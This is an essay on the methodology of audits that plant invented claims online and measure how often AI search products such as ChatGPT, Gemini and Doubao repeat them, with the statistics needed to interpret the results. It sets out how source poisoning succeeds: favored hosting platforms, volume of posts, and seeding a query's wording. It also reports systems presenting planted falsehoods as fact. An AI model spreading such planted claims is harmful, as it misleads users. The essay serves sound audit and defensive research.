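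Some AI search systems also favor particular hosts. Before planting any content, Liu and colleagues put 120 ordinary questions to ten systems. Baidu's Wenxin took 20% of its citations from Baijiahao, a Baidu-owned publishing platform that none of the other nine systems cited. ByteDance's Doubao took 26% of its citations from ByteDance's own sites, 13.5 times the share those sites received from the other systems. An auditor who published only on Baijiahao would find Wenxin uniquely easy to influence, mostly because Wenxin favors Baidu's own platform.

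For their main experiment, the Fudan researchers therefore chose, for each system, the most-cited platform where they could publish. This treats the systems more evenly, but the resulting rates are for favorable hosting and would probably be lower for a page on an ordinary site.

The researchers tested the effect of the platform directly with their pairs of articles about five real travel destinations. They put one article in each pair on a platform that the systems often cited and the other on one that the systems rarely or never cited. The often-cited platform produced the first citation or marker in all five pairs, which would happen by chance only one time in 32. The researchers then kept adding articles on the other platform to see how many it would take to get any response. It took 20 in the best case, while in the worst case 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site went uncited for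 a week.

The five-out-of-five result is decent evidence that the platform matters. The figures of 20 and 40 are much harder to interpret, because the researchers added posts over time and the first post might eventually have appeared without the others. The paper gives no indexing record for the WordPress site, so its posts could have failed at the first stage, as the Abu Dhabi team's unsubmitted pages did. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the figures as an exchange rate between platforms.

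### A null result on day two

Germain saw his claims in answers within a day, which may have given readers the impression that these systems pick up everything overnight. In the Fudan team's daily checks, the systems that cited the planted articles took anywhere from 24 hours to more than five days to do so for the first time. Doubao cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol articles on day 1. ChatGPT and Wenxin built up slowly between days 3 and 5. (In a separate case, Doubao cited an article about an hour after a marketing firm hired by the team had finished posting.)

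The delay also varies by topic within the same system. Alibaba's Qwen never cited the invented protocol in 15 days of questions, but it cited the articles on junior programmers and the invented keyboard on day 1. An auditor therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one topic will hold for another.

Eight of the ten systems cited the protocol within the first week. About half of the eight had not yet done so on day two, judging by how many answers each gave after its first citation. A report written that day would have listed them as resistant, along with the two that never cited it. Tencent's Yuanbao, the extreme case, first cited a planted article on day seven, and all five of its answers that day linked to one. An audit that stopped on day six would have given Yuanbao a citation rate of zero. With day seven included, the rate was about 14% for the whole week, or 100% since the first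 citation.

Across all three subjects, the choice of starting point changes the result almost as much. The full-week citation rate of 17.5% rises to 47% if counting starts, for each system and subject, on the day of the first citation. Neither figure is the chance that a system cites a page it has indexed. The lower one includes days when some systems probably didn't have the articles. The higher one leaves out any subject a system never cited, and it starts each count on a day with at least one citation, which pushes it up. Starting the count from evidence that doesn't depend on the answers, such as an indexing record, would avoid both problems.

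Guerra and colleagues began asking questions after AI crawlers had arrived on day ten and repeated them daily. They took their final sample on day 25, once each system gave the same outcome as on the previous day for more than 80% of the topics. This rule is sensible because it stops researchers from picking the day with the most striking result. However, a topic also has the same outcome every day if no system has indexed its page. Sonar Pro met the threshold with 46 of 56 topics (82%). If the 15 unsubmitted pages were absent throughout, as they were on the final day, only 31 of the other 41 topics (76%) were stable, which is below the threshold.

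A null result is informative only if there is evidence that the system could have used the page. An indexing record can provide that evidence. A true control page, which Germain lacked, can also provide it if the system repeats the page's content. Without such evidence, the auditor can report only that the marker had not appeared by day two.

### More articles, or different topics

Liu and colleagues also tested whether publishing more articles about a subject leads to more citations. They invented six pieces of futuristic military equipment and published 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 articles about them on the Chinese portal Sohu. These received 24, 61, 65, 80, 98 and 128 citations, respectively.

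The subject and publication time changed along with the number of articles. The single article was about a power backpack and the 20 articles were about a brain implant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of publishing 20 articles from the effect of writing about brain implants. The team's follow-up shows how much the subject alone can matter. It used three posts for each of ten subjects, and the number of answers linking to a subject's posts ranged from 0 to 122 out of 210.

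Random differences between subjects would rarely produce this sequence, though, because six unrelated numbers fall into rising order only one time in 720. Something that increased along with the number of articles probably drove the citations up. It may well have been the articles themselves, but it could also have been the age of the posts, if the researchers published the larger batches earlier.

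Counting citations also exaggerates the rise, because an answer that links to four planted articles counts four times. Five questions put to ten systems make 50 answers per subject if the researchers asked each question once, as their description suggests. On that assumption, the 128 citations averaged more than two per answer. The share of answers with any planted link can't have risen fivefold, because the 24 citations of a single article imply that nearly half of the answers linked to it. To isolate the effect of volume, an auditor would assign several subjects at random to each number of articles, publish all the articles on the same day and count the answers that link to any of them. The results also differed by system. Grok's citations rose at every step, Google's AI search cited only the smallest batches, and ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles.

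### Citations that outlast the page

After asking their questions on day 11, Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles from the main experiment and continued asking for four more days. The number of citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted protocol articles every day from day 12 to day 15, and several other systems cited them occasionally. Citations of the junior-programmer articles had stopped by day 12. Oddly, Qwen cited the keyboard articles before the deletion, but Yuanbao and Doubao cited them afterwards.

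If a system links to a page that has been deleted, the link must come from something that the system or its search provider had stored. The system can't have read the page live, and a copy reposted elsewhere would have had a different address. Auditors can therefore delete a page to help tell whether a system answers from stored copies or fetches pages afresh.

Four days of results show only that the traces can last at least that long. The team also can't attribute the whole drop to the deletion, because the daily counts were already fluctuating and it had no comparable articles that stayed online. Leaving a few true, harmless pages in place would have shown how citations change without deletion.

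A deleted page can also affect the next test. If the auditor then publishes a revised version on the same subject, the answers being scored may still draw on the old one. A fresh baseline check would catch this, and the auditor needs to keep querying the system after removal anyway as part of cleaning up.

### When the audit becomes a source

Once other people write about a planted claim, its markers no longer point to a single page. The Grok answer that a reader pasted under Schneier's post included two good markers, the 7.5 hot dogs and the name of the nonexistent championship, but it also explained that Germain's article was deliberately fake. A script searching for markers would have counted a hit, although Grok may have taken everything from press coverage and never retrieved Germain's page.

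Links don't solve the problem. When Gizmodo pressed Google's AI Overview, the Overview mentioned a "misinformation case" and attributed the discovery to "a recent study", but linked to neither Germain's page nor his BBC report. ChatGPT linked to his page, along with several follow-ups, including his own Bluesky post. That answer would raise the citation rate, though the follow-ups may have led ChatGPT to the page.

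The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has seen AI answers change after it published new articles. Since February 2026, its reporters have asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each false claim just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window corrected themselves after publication. For an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to change their answers, while two other Gemini models kept repeating the error. Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that it left unchecked, so other news coverage or ordinary variation could explain some of the corrections, though they are less likely to explain the answers that drew on its own articles.

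Planted content can permanently contaminate later tests. In April 2024, Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania, a condition scientists had made up, as a real illness. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, so repeating the original questions today would also test how well AI search uses Wikipedia.

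An auditor can limit the damage by keeping the subject secret until the last answers are collected, recording the date of the first outside mention, and separately analyzing any answers collected after that date. The secrecy ends when the auditor publishes the report. The Abu Dhabi paper lists all 56 topics, and its planted pages are online for other researchers. The Fudan paper names the Cactus Gravity Protocol and prints its markers. Publishing these details lets others check the work, but it also makes the topics unusable in later audits.

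Researchers who want to know whether AI search has improved by next year will need new topics, so a change in the score may come from the topics instead of the systems. In the Abu Dhabi data, differences between topics accounted for about 37% of the variation remaining after accounting for hosting, system and the other measured factors. To address this, researchers can prepare twice as many topics as the first audit needs, publish a random half, and keep the rest offline and unnamed until the follow-up.

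## Prompts, accounts and personalization

Even when a planted page is in the index, the result depends on how the auditor words the question and on what data the system has about the person asking. The question may name the invented subject ("What is the Cactus Gravity Protocol?"), which gives the system a search term that leads straight to the planted page. It may presuppose the claim ("Why are so many small aircraft red?"), and a language model can make up reasons without finding any page. Or it may ask whether the claim is true, which can lead the system to look for evidence against it. AI answers about bixonimania, the made-up illness, also changed with the wording of the question.

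### The Xarumei test

The best-known example comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) describes inventing a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei. He checked that the name had no Google results, then built the company's website in about an hour with an AI tool. He had the chatbot Grok write 56 questions, most of which assumed something false. For example, they asked which celebrity had endorsed the paperweights or how the company was handling the backlash over a defective batch.

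He put the questions to eight AI products. He typed them by hand into AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and sent them to the others through their APIs (application programming interfaces, which let a program query a system without the consumer app).

For a second round, Makosiewicz added an FAQ to the company's site that denied many of the false premises, and he published three stories that contradicted both the FAQ and each other. A blog post claimed the company had 23 artisans in "Nova City", California. A Reddit post by a supposed insider described a Seattle workshop with 11 artisans and a founder named Robert Martinez. A Medium article, presented as an investigation, debunked the more obvious lies and then added new ones, including a founder named Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland. He then repeated the 56 questions.

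| Product | First round: company site only | Second round: FAQ and three false stories added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-5 | 53 or 54 of 56 right | Cited the FAQ in 84% of answers; repeated planted claims in under 7% |
| Gemini | Often refused to treat the company as real | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories; planted claims in 37–39% of answers |
| AI Mode | Often refused to treat the company as real | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories |
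| Perplexity | Failed about 40%, confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi | Repeated planted founders, cities and figures as fact; planted claims in 37–39% of answers |
| Grok | Mixed right answers with invented artisans and stones | Repeated planted founders, cities and figures as fact |
| Copilot | Coped with neutral questions, made things up for leading ones | Blended all three stories |
| Claude | Said the company did not exist | Said the company did not exist |

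In the first round, a leading question was enough to produce a false answer. Makosiewicz had not yet planted any stories when he asked Copilot why everyone on X was praising the paperweights. No such posts existed, but Copilot replied that the paperweights had become "a cult favorite among professionals". Perplexity was wrong on about 40% of the questions in this round and repeated planted claims in 37–39% of its answers after he planted the stories. He scored the two rounds differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an auditor who had run only the second round might have blamed the planted stories for all of Perplexity's errors.

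Good markers, such as Jennifer Lawson of Portland, help here. "Nova City" is not a good marker because it appeared in a first-round question before the blog post existed.

### Which objections survive

Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* classed 49 of the 56 questions as leading and the other seven as attempts to verify something. Even some of those seven assume a lot. Asking whether a Xarumei listing on Etsy comes from an official seller, for example, presupposes that the listing exists.

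This objection is valid for the percentages. The 37–39% figure describes questions built mostly on false premises, and the figure for neutral questions could be much lower. But the objection can't explain why Gemini's answers went from expressing doubt about the company to naming its founder, because the questions were the same in both rounds. It also can't explain why questions that misled Copilot didn't mislead ChatGPT. Real users also ask leading questions, often without knowing it. Makosiewicz could have answered much of the criticism by reporting the leading and verifying questions separately, though with only seven verifying questions, a single answer would change their rate by 14 points.

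Search Engine Journal also objected that Xarumei was not a real brand, so its website had no better claim to be official than the Reddit post did. A real company has years of links, reviews and mentions that a search system can use to identify its site. This objection is right, so the test can't show that a Medium article would override an established company's website. But the critique goes too far in concluding that the test contained no truths or lies. Claims about Jennifer Lawson were false whichever site made them, because she does not exist. And ChatGPT did treat the FAQ as official, presumably because it was on a site with the company's name.

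The objection about content is at least as serious. The planted stories gave names, places and production figures, while the FAQ mostly denied claims or declined to disclose information. A system asked how many paperweights the company makes could therefore either repeat a planted number or give none. A test of whether systems prefer a false story to an official one needs an official site that states the company's staff size and location in as much detail as the false stories do.

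The critique also reinterprets two of the scores. It points out that Claude may have looked skeptical only because it never read the website, which Makosiewicz partly concedes. This is the indexing problem again. The critique credits Perplexity with sensibly guessing that the user had misspelled Xiaomi, but that is hard to accept when the questions were about paperweights and Perplexity insisted that the company made smartphones. Asking the user which company they meant would have been better.

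### Tone and vocabulary

Guerra and colleagues made the excited version of each question by adding a phrase such as "This sounds intriguing" to the neutral version, and the skeptical version by adding one such as "I have some doubts about". The table combines the three AI systems, so each row covers 168 answers. The middle column leaves out the few answers that only listed the page as a source.

| Tone | Planted page appeared | Came with a warning | Repeated without a warning |
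|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 57 (34%) | 14 of 55 (25%) | 41 (24%) |
| Neutral | 52 (31%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 42 (25%) |
| Skeptical | 47 (28%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 26 (15%) |

The researchers found a reliable effect of tone on warnings, but not on whether the page appeared. They conclude that skepticism helps only weakly. The last column suggests it may help a little more than that: skeptical questions drew unhedged repetition in 15% of answers, compared with 25% for neutral ones. The researchers didn't test that difference, but it is large enough that an auditor who asks only skeptical questions could report a noticeably safer system than one who asks only neutral ones.

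Planted pages appeared more often when the question included phrases from them. The researchers ranked the two-word phrases on each page by how well they matched the page's overall meaning, then had ChatGPT add the top two to the neutral question. For the 5G conspiracy page, these were "relocation 5G" and "rural development". The planted pages appeared in 65 of 168 answers (39%), up from 52 with the neutral wording, and the rate rose on all three systems. Asking the system to look for newer discussions raised the count only to 57, with no change on ChatGPT.

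A more loaded question doesn't always favor the planted page, though. The page's odds of success were lowest for questions that presupposed a conspiracy, at about 0.3 times the average, and highest for questions about breaking news, at about 3.6 times. The researchers suggest that conspiratorial wording may trigger safeguards. But each kind of data void had its own topics and question templates, so the study can't separate the effect of the question from that of the claim.

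### Questions nobody has primed

All of these questions included terms or premises that a user would have to pick up somewhere first. Guerra and colleagues make this explicit with the example of someone in a parents' forum who praises an invented supplement called Ulvexa and urges others to look it up. Their test covers a parent who then asks whether Ulvexa is safe for children, but not one who asks which supplements are safe for children.

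The planted page may be the only match for a question that contains "Ulvexa". The second parent's question doesn't include the name, so the page competes with everything written about children's supplements, and nothing in the question would lead the system to search for Ulvexa. A system could therefore repeat the page every time someone uses the name and never mention it to anyone else. The Fudan team's weaker results for junior programmers, a subject with many competing pages, are consistent with this.

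A high marker rate for questions containing an invented name measures the danger only to people who already know that name. To measure the danger to everyone else, the auditor also has to ask questions that don't contain the name, such as which luxury paperweights make a good gift, and report those answers separately. The rate for those questions may well be zero, which would also be useful to know.

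### What the system knows about the asker

Saved memories can change what ChatGPT searches for. In OpenAI's example, if a user who has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* describes a similar feature that uses Gmail and Google Photos, although users have to opt in, according to Android Authority's *Google Search now knows what you did last summer* (2026).

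Personalization can also affect which sources a system cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports an audit in which AI agents, given information about a user, shifted their citations toward sources that matched the user's preferences or political party. It concludes that such agents resemble personalized social media more than traditional search engines.

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same prompts into their own accounts. When asked to recommend five companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of answers through the API and 35% of answers in users' accounts. The gap can't all be attributed to personalization, because the users were on the consumer apps and the comparison answers came from the API. Separating the two effects would have required answers from the same apps without any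 user history. The models are also old now, and the test did not involve web search.

Memory can interfere with planted-content audits because it may store the auditor's own questions. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analyzed 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates and found that the system made 95% of them without a request from the user. An auditor who asks about red aircraft on Monday may therefore find on Thursday that the account has stored information about them. Creating a chosen memory on purpose can be difficult. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tried to give two ChatGPT accounts different political outlooks, and in one case needed eight prompts before ChatGPT saved anything. An auditor who wants two different accounts, or two identical ones, should read what each has stored before and after the test.

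Location has the best recent measurements. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, sent 300 commercial questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs and collected 31,200 answers. They asked every question twice under each condition, then compared the cited domains using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of domains that two answers share by the number of different domains in both together. Their measure of localization is

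localization = overlap between identical requests − overlap between requests from different places

An index of zero means that location makes no difference beyond ordinary variation. ChatGPT responded to the location that the program declared and ignored the network the request came from. Its index for "near me" questions was 0.14 between two US cities and 0.28 between cities in different countries. Gemini ignored the declared location and followed the country of the network. Its index between countries was 0.43 for "near me" questions and still 0.23 for questions such as which robot vacuum is best, where location shouldn't matter much. An auditor who runs Gemini from London and a colleague who repeats the test from New York may therefore get different sources even for a claim unrelated to either city.

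The result for ChatGPT's API doesn't apply to its app. OpenAI says the app estimates location from the user's IP address and warns that a VPN, which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, can affect the estimate. An auditor using the app should therefore control the network as well as any location settings.

There is less evidence on language and subscription tier. Chen and Koudas asked everything in English, so the differences they found between countries don't show the effect of changing the language. OpenAI offers web search on all ChatGPT plans and to people who aren't signed in, but usage limits and memory features differ by plan. Until someone measures these effects, an auditor should record the language and plan, keep both fixed, and limit the conclusion to that combination.

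### Controls from the Google search audits

Researchers worked out most of the necessary controls more than a decade ago. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, extended a 2013 study of Google to include Bing and DuckDuckGo. To test one attribute, such as gender, they created otherwise identical accounts: one male, one female, one "other", and a second female account as a control. All the accounts sent the same query at the same moment. Any difference between the two female accounts' results had to be noise, such as from Google testing a new ranking on some users.

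They also sent all traffic from neighboring internet addresses to a single data center and used the ordinary search page instead of an API. They waited 11 minutes between queries because they had found that one search could affect the next. For example, someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters would see results about the chain's stores in Hawaii. On Google, the effect disappeared after 10 minutes.

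One study recruited 200 people with Google accounts and had two fresh accounts repeat each person's searches at the same time. The users' results differed from a fresh account's more often than the two fresh accounts' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points. In the study's tests with artificial accounts, only being logged in and the IP address had a measurable effect on results, while age, gender, browser and search history did not.

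Simultaneous queries still work. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia, Hannák and colleagues put 117 shopping questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and sent each one to the matching API within 0.3 seconds of capturing the answer. The duplicate control has become more important because results for identical requests now vary much more. In Hannák's pilot, two identical browsers searching Google got sets of results with an average overlap of 0.998. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question on logged-out ChatGPT, the cited domains overlapped by only 26%. The repeats were about two and a half hours apart, which accounts for some of the difference, but surely not most.

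The 11-minute wait does not prevent carry-over from a memory that lasts for weeks. Guerra and colleagues switched off saved memories and chat history in ChatGPT. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a new browser profile and a logged-out session for every question. Both methods prevent carry-over, but they also remove the personalization that many real users have. Steering traffic to one data center probably helps less than it used to, because an AI search product may send its searches to another company's index.

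Changing one attribute at a time is still the right principle, but it is hard to apply to memory because the system writes part of it. Artificial accounts may also be poor stand-ins for people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) warns that accounts following fixed rules can be "flat". By contrast, when Wang and colleagues simulated users by giving the model short written profiles, the recommendations tended to be even more varied than those real users received.

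### Subtracting the noise

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a memory of working in aviation changes how often planted claims appear (the numbers in this example are invented). Accounts A1 and A2 have empty memories, and account B1 has the aviation memory. The auditor uses all three to ask about 100 planted topics at the same moment and records whether each answer contains a marker. The results for A1 and A2 differ on 12 topics, and those for A1 and B1 differ on 30. The auditor can attribute 12 of those 30 differences to noise and the other 18 to the aviation memory.

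This works well when identical accounts nearly always agree, as they did on Google in 2012, but it can fail completely with noisier systems. For example, an A account might have a 50% chance of showing the marker on each of 100 topics, while a B account has a 90% chance on the 50 topics related to aviation and a 10% chance on the other 50. Two A accounts will disagree on about 50 topics, and so will an A and a B, so the subtraction gives about zero even though the memory has a large effect. Comparing overall marker rates won't reveal the effect, since both kinds of account average 50%.

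The remedy is a second aviation account, B2. B1 and B2 disagree on only about 18 topics, so the average noise is (50 + 18) / 2 = 34, and subtracting that from 50 leaves 16 points. In general, if *p* is the chance that an A account shows the marker on a topic and *q* is the chance for a B account, then

- two A accounts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*);
- two B accounts disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*);
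- an A and a B disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only when the two kinds of account have the same chance. Squaring makes the difference look small. A 40-point gap in the chance of seeing the marker produces only 16 points of extra disagreement, so the auditor should also report marker rates by type of topic.

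### Consumer app or API

The same subtraction can show whether an API is a fair substitute for the consumer app. Guerra and colleagues used an API only where they had verified that it matched the consumer interface under equivalent settings. The Gemini and Perplexity APIs matched, but ChatGPT's did not, so they collected ChatGPT's answers through the web interface.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a mismatch for Gemini too. The table shows the average overlap in cited domains.

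| | App repeated | API repeated | App against API |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.0% | 37.9% | 12.0% |
| Gemini | 29.8% | 43.0% | 14.8% |

The overlap between app and API was lower than the average overlap for the two kinds of repeat, by about 20 points for ChatGPT and 22 for Gemini. The repeats were hours apart and the app-API pairs were almost simultaneous, so these figures, if anything, understate the gap. The researchers couldn't confirm that ChatGPT's app and API were running the same model, so a difference in models may explain part of its gap. That matters little to an auditor who wants to know what consumers see.

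Other comparisons also found differences between the app and the API. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, asked ChatGPT 401 benchmark questions through both routes, three times each. With search on, the app and API had only 4% of their cited pages in common. The researchers don't report how much the cited pages overlapped between repeats of the same route, so it's unclear from that figure alone how much of the gap is noise. They did compare repeats for the answers themselves, and answers differed between the app and API 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as they differed between repeats of the less consistent route. In a study of more than 24,000 answers to German-language news questions, reported by The Decoder, ChatGPT's API relied more on encyclopedias and niche sites than its web version did. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual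 Standards*, found systematic differences in how the web and API versions of ChatGPT and Gemini moderate sensitive statements, which could matter for a planted claim about health or politics.

The two findings on Gemini don't necessarily conflict, because the teams tested different Gemini models and their questions gave the systems very different numbers of pages to choose from. Hundreds of pages recommend phones, so the app and the API can easily pick different ones. When only one page discusses algorithmic sanctuary zones, both will probably find that page or nothing. A match on invented subjects is therefore weak evidence that the API can stand in for the app on subjects with many competing sources. Makosiewicz used APIs for every product except AI Mode, so his ranking of ChatGPT above Gemini and Perplexity applies to their APIs and may not hold for the apps that most people use.

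## Random variation and sample size

An auditor can keep the page, question, account and route fixed and still get a different answer a minute later. Because of this nondeterminism, a single answer is one draw from the many the product might have given. To estimate a rate, the auditor needs repeated draws and has to work out which of them count as separate evidence.

### Where the variation comes from

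A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, then usually picking one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early on can change everything after it. In AI search, the model also writes the search queries, and different wording can bring back different pages.

Answers can still vary when the random picking is switched off. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the last digit of a sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order of the additions inside the model. When two words are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, so the answer may depend on how busy the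 server is.

The search results also change, because crawlers add and drop pages and because search companies test new rankings on some of their users. A company can replace the model, or change when the model searches the web, without telling anyone.

These causes are hard to separate from outside. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 answers but couldn't tell how much of the variation came from retrieval, from the writing of the answer or from experiments by the companies. They found that retrieval probably doesn't explain all of it. Even when two ChatGPT answers reported the same search query and cited the same domains, their lists of items scored only 0.82 for similarity, where 1 means identical.

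### How much the answers vary

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that call for a list. They asked each question 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States, without logging in. Two answers to the same request named a different first item 32% of the time. The researchers collected all the answers within four days in July 2026, and answers given close together were no more alike than answers given further apart, so gradual change can't explain the disagreement.

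This matters for any audit that, like Germain's, asks which item comes first. Eight repeats will almost always identify a clear leader, but if the top two items are within 10 percentage points of each other, eight repeats find the true leader only about half the time, and 25 repeats only about 60% of the time. In such cases it is better to report how often each item comes first.

Cited sources vary even more. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) reports that the overlap in sources between answers to the same question within 24 hours, again measured by the Jaccard index, averaged 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the subject. From one day to the next, the overlap was 0.34 to 0.42. The two ranges are only roughly comparable, because the first leaves out answers with no citations, but waiting a day seems to add little variation.

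Measuring citations months apart adds a lot of variation. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet service to three products' APIs every day for 90 days. A page's citation count on odd days predicted its count on even days well, with a correlation of 0.82, so the daily noise largely averaged out. But when they compared pages of the same website across two-week periods, the distribution of citations among those pages drifted. Periods ten weeks apart shared only 14% of their variation for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and none for Perplexity (which cited nothing in 96% of its answers, so its figure rests on little data). More repeats in one week make an estimate more precise for that week, but they don't keep it accurate into the next quarter.

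Averages can also hide how results vary. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested Reddit Answers, which answers questions from Reddit posts, by immediately repeating the same questions. The median overlap in evidence was 0.60, but few questions were near the middle, and most returned either the same posts or very different ones. Small edits to a question add further variation. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that cosmetic changes to a query cut the similarity of the sources in Google's AI Overviews by 29% compared with running the same query twice.

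Results for invented topics are probably steadier, because few other pages answer the question. In the Abu Dhabi study by Guerra and colleagues, 82–86% of topics, depending on the system, had the same outcome on the last two days of questioning, but only 66–77% had the same outcome on all of the last five days. The 23 topics that produced no hit on the final day probably raise both figures.

An auditor can't easily predict which questions will be unstable. In the data from Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, differences between individual questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability, while subject area, product and country together accounted for less than 5%. Questions the researchers wrote themselves were also more stable than those from existing collections. An auditor who tests only their own neat questions may therefore underestimate how much answers vary for other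 people.

### What one success can show

Suppose an auditor asks one question once, and the marker appears. The margin of error in most textbooks, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of answers, gives 100% plus or minus zero. That is obviously wrong. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. It contains all the true rates for which the observed share would be within *z* standard errors of what one would expect:

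(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96, so *z*² is about 3.84. With one success in one try, both *p* and *n* are 1, and the formula becomes (1 + 1.92 ± 1.92) / 4.84, or about 21% to 100%. The product may repeat the claim every time or only about one time in five. One failure in one try gives an equally wide interval, 0% to 79%. Ten successes in ten tries still give an interval of 72% to 100%.

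Schulte and colleagues recommend asking each question at least seven times to estimate how often a brand appears, and eight times for sources, because this brought the average standard error in their data below 10 percentage points. Many of their brands presumably appeared nearly always or nearly never, which makes a rate easy to estimate. For a marker that appears half the time, seven independent answers give a standard error of 19 points, and reducing it to 10 points takes 25.

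### Ten topics or 2,100 answers

The Wilson interval assumes that observations are independent, but answers about the same planted page are not, because they all depend on how that page ranks and how plausible its claim sounds.

In their follow-up with ten invented topics, Liu and colleagues report Wilson intervals for two results. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker (59.6% to 98.2%), and 680 of the 2,100 answers cited a planted post (30.4% to 34.4%). The first interval is nearly 39 percentage points wide, while the second is only four.

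The narrow interval is a reasonable estimate of how often these ten systems would cite these posts if someone asked about the same ten topics many more times. Even then it is somewhat too narrow, because a system that cites a post one day will probably cite it again the next. For a claim about invented topics in general, the researchers have a sample of ten. Posts on a new topic might be cited as often as those about the photography project, which appeared in 58% of answers, or never, like those about the aroma storage box.

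Treating each topic's citation rate, calculated from the published results, as a single observation leaves the average at 32.4% but widens the interval to about 21% to 44%. The wider interval still assumes that the ten topics resemble a random sample of the topics the auditor cares about, and no calculation can guarantee that for topics that researchers made up.

### Correcting for clustering

An auditor who has several answers per topic can estimate how much the clustering costs. The usual correction is

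design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of answers per topic and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between topics. If the ICC is 0, answers about one topic are no more alike than answers about different topics, and each counts in full. If it is 1, all answers about a topic are the same, and nine of them are worth one. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

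Guerra and colleagues have nine answers per topic (three systems and three tones) and report an intraclass correlation of 0.366. The design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.366, or about 3.9, so the 504 answers provide about as much information as 128 independent ones. The margin of error around the 31% success rate grows from about 4 percentage points to about 8.

This figure is rough because the published ICC is on the log-odds scale, which the statistical model uses instead of percentages. The ICC also describes only the differences between topics that remain after adjusting for hosting, type of data void and other factors, whereas the 31% is unadjusted.

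The paper also lists the results for every topic, so the shortcut can be checked directly. Of the 56 topics, 23 never produced a hit, and one produced a hit in all nine answers. The spread of the 56 results gives a design effect of about 4.7, an effective sample size of about 108 and a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points. The shortcut's margin was therefore slightly too small, but much closer than the margin from treating the answers as independent. Guerra and colleagues account for the clustering in their statistical model, though they give the 31% without an interval.

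The correction applies to an overall rate. When an auditor compares two systems on the same topics, a topic that is easy for both affects both rates, so much of the variation between topics cancels out.

### Counting rules that inflate a rate

An auditor can report very different rates from the same answers without misstating any of them.

Counting only from the first success raises the citation rate in the main experiment by Liu and colleagues from 17.5% to 46.9%. The number of successes stays at 176, because none can come before the first, but the number of answers counted falls from 1,004 to 375.

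Indexing delays probably explain part of that rise, but counting each system only from its first citation raises the rate even when there is no delay. Suppose seven systems each answer one question a day for a week, and each cites the page once, on a different day. The full-week rate is 7 citations in 49 answers, or 14%. Counting each system from its first citation gives 7 in 28, or 25%. Liu and colleagues give the full-week rate first, label the other one clearly and warn that the two aren't directly comparable. A news story that quoted only the higher figure would omit this context.

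An audit can also call a topic a success if any of its answers contains a hit. With 210 answers per topic, as in the ten-subject follow-up, a system that repeats the claim only 1% of the time would have a 1 − 0.99²¹⁰, or about 88%, chance of producing a success if the answers are independent. Real answers cluster, which lowers that figure, but a few coincidental marker matches would raise it. The nine successes in the follow-up weren't flukes of this sort, because each had planted links in at least 22% of its answers. Readers can see this because Liu and colleagues state their success rule and publish the rate for every topic. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who keeps asking until the marker appears and then takes a screenshot. If the true rate is 10%, 22 tries give about a 90% chance of getting that screenshot.

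An auditor can also choose the measurement day after seeing the results. Suppose the true rate is 30% and the auditor collects 50 independent answers on each of ten days. The highest of the ten daily rates will be about 40% on average, by chance alone.

Guerra and colleagues guarded against this fairly well by deciding in advance to stop once more than 80% of each system's outcomes matched the previous day's. A system that consistently ignores the pages meets this rule as easily as one that consistently cites them.

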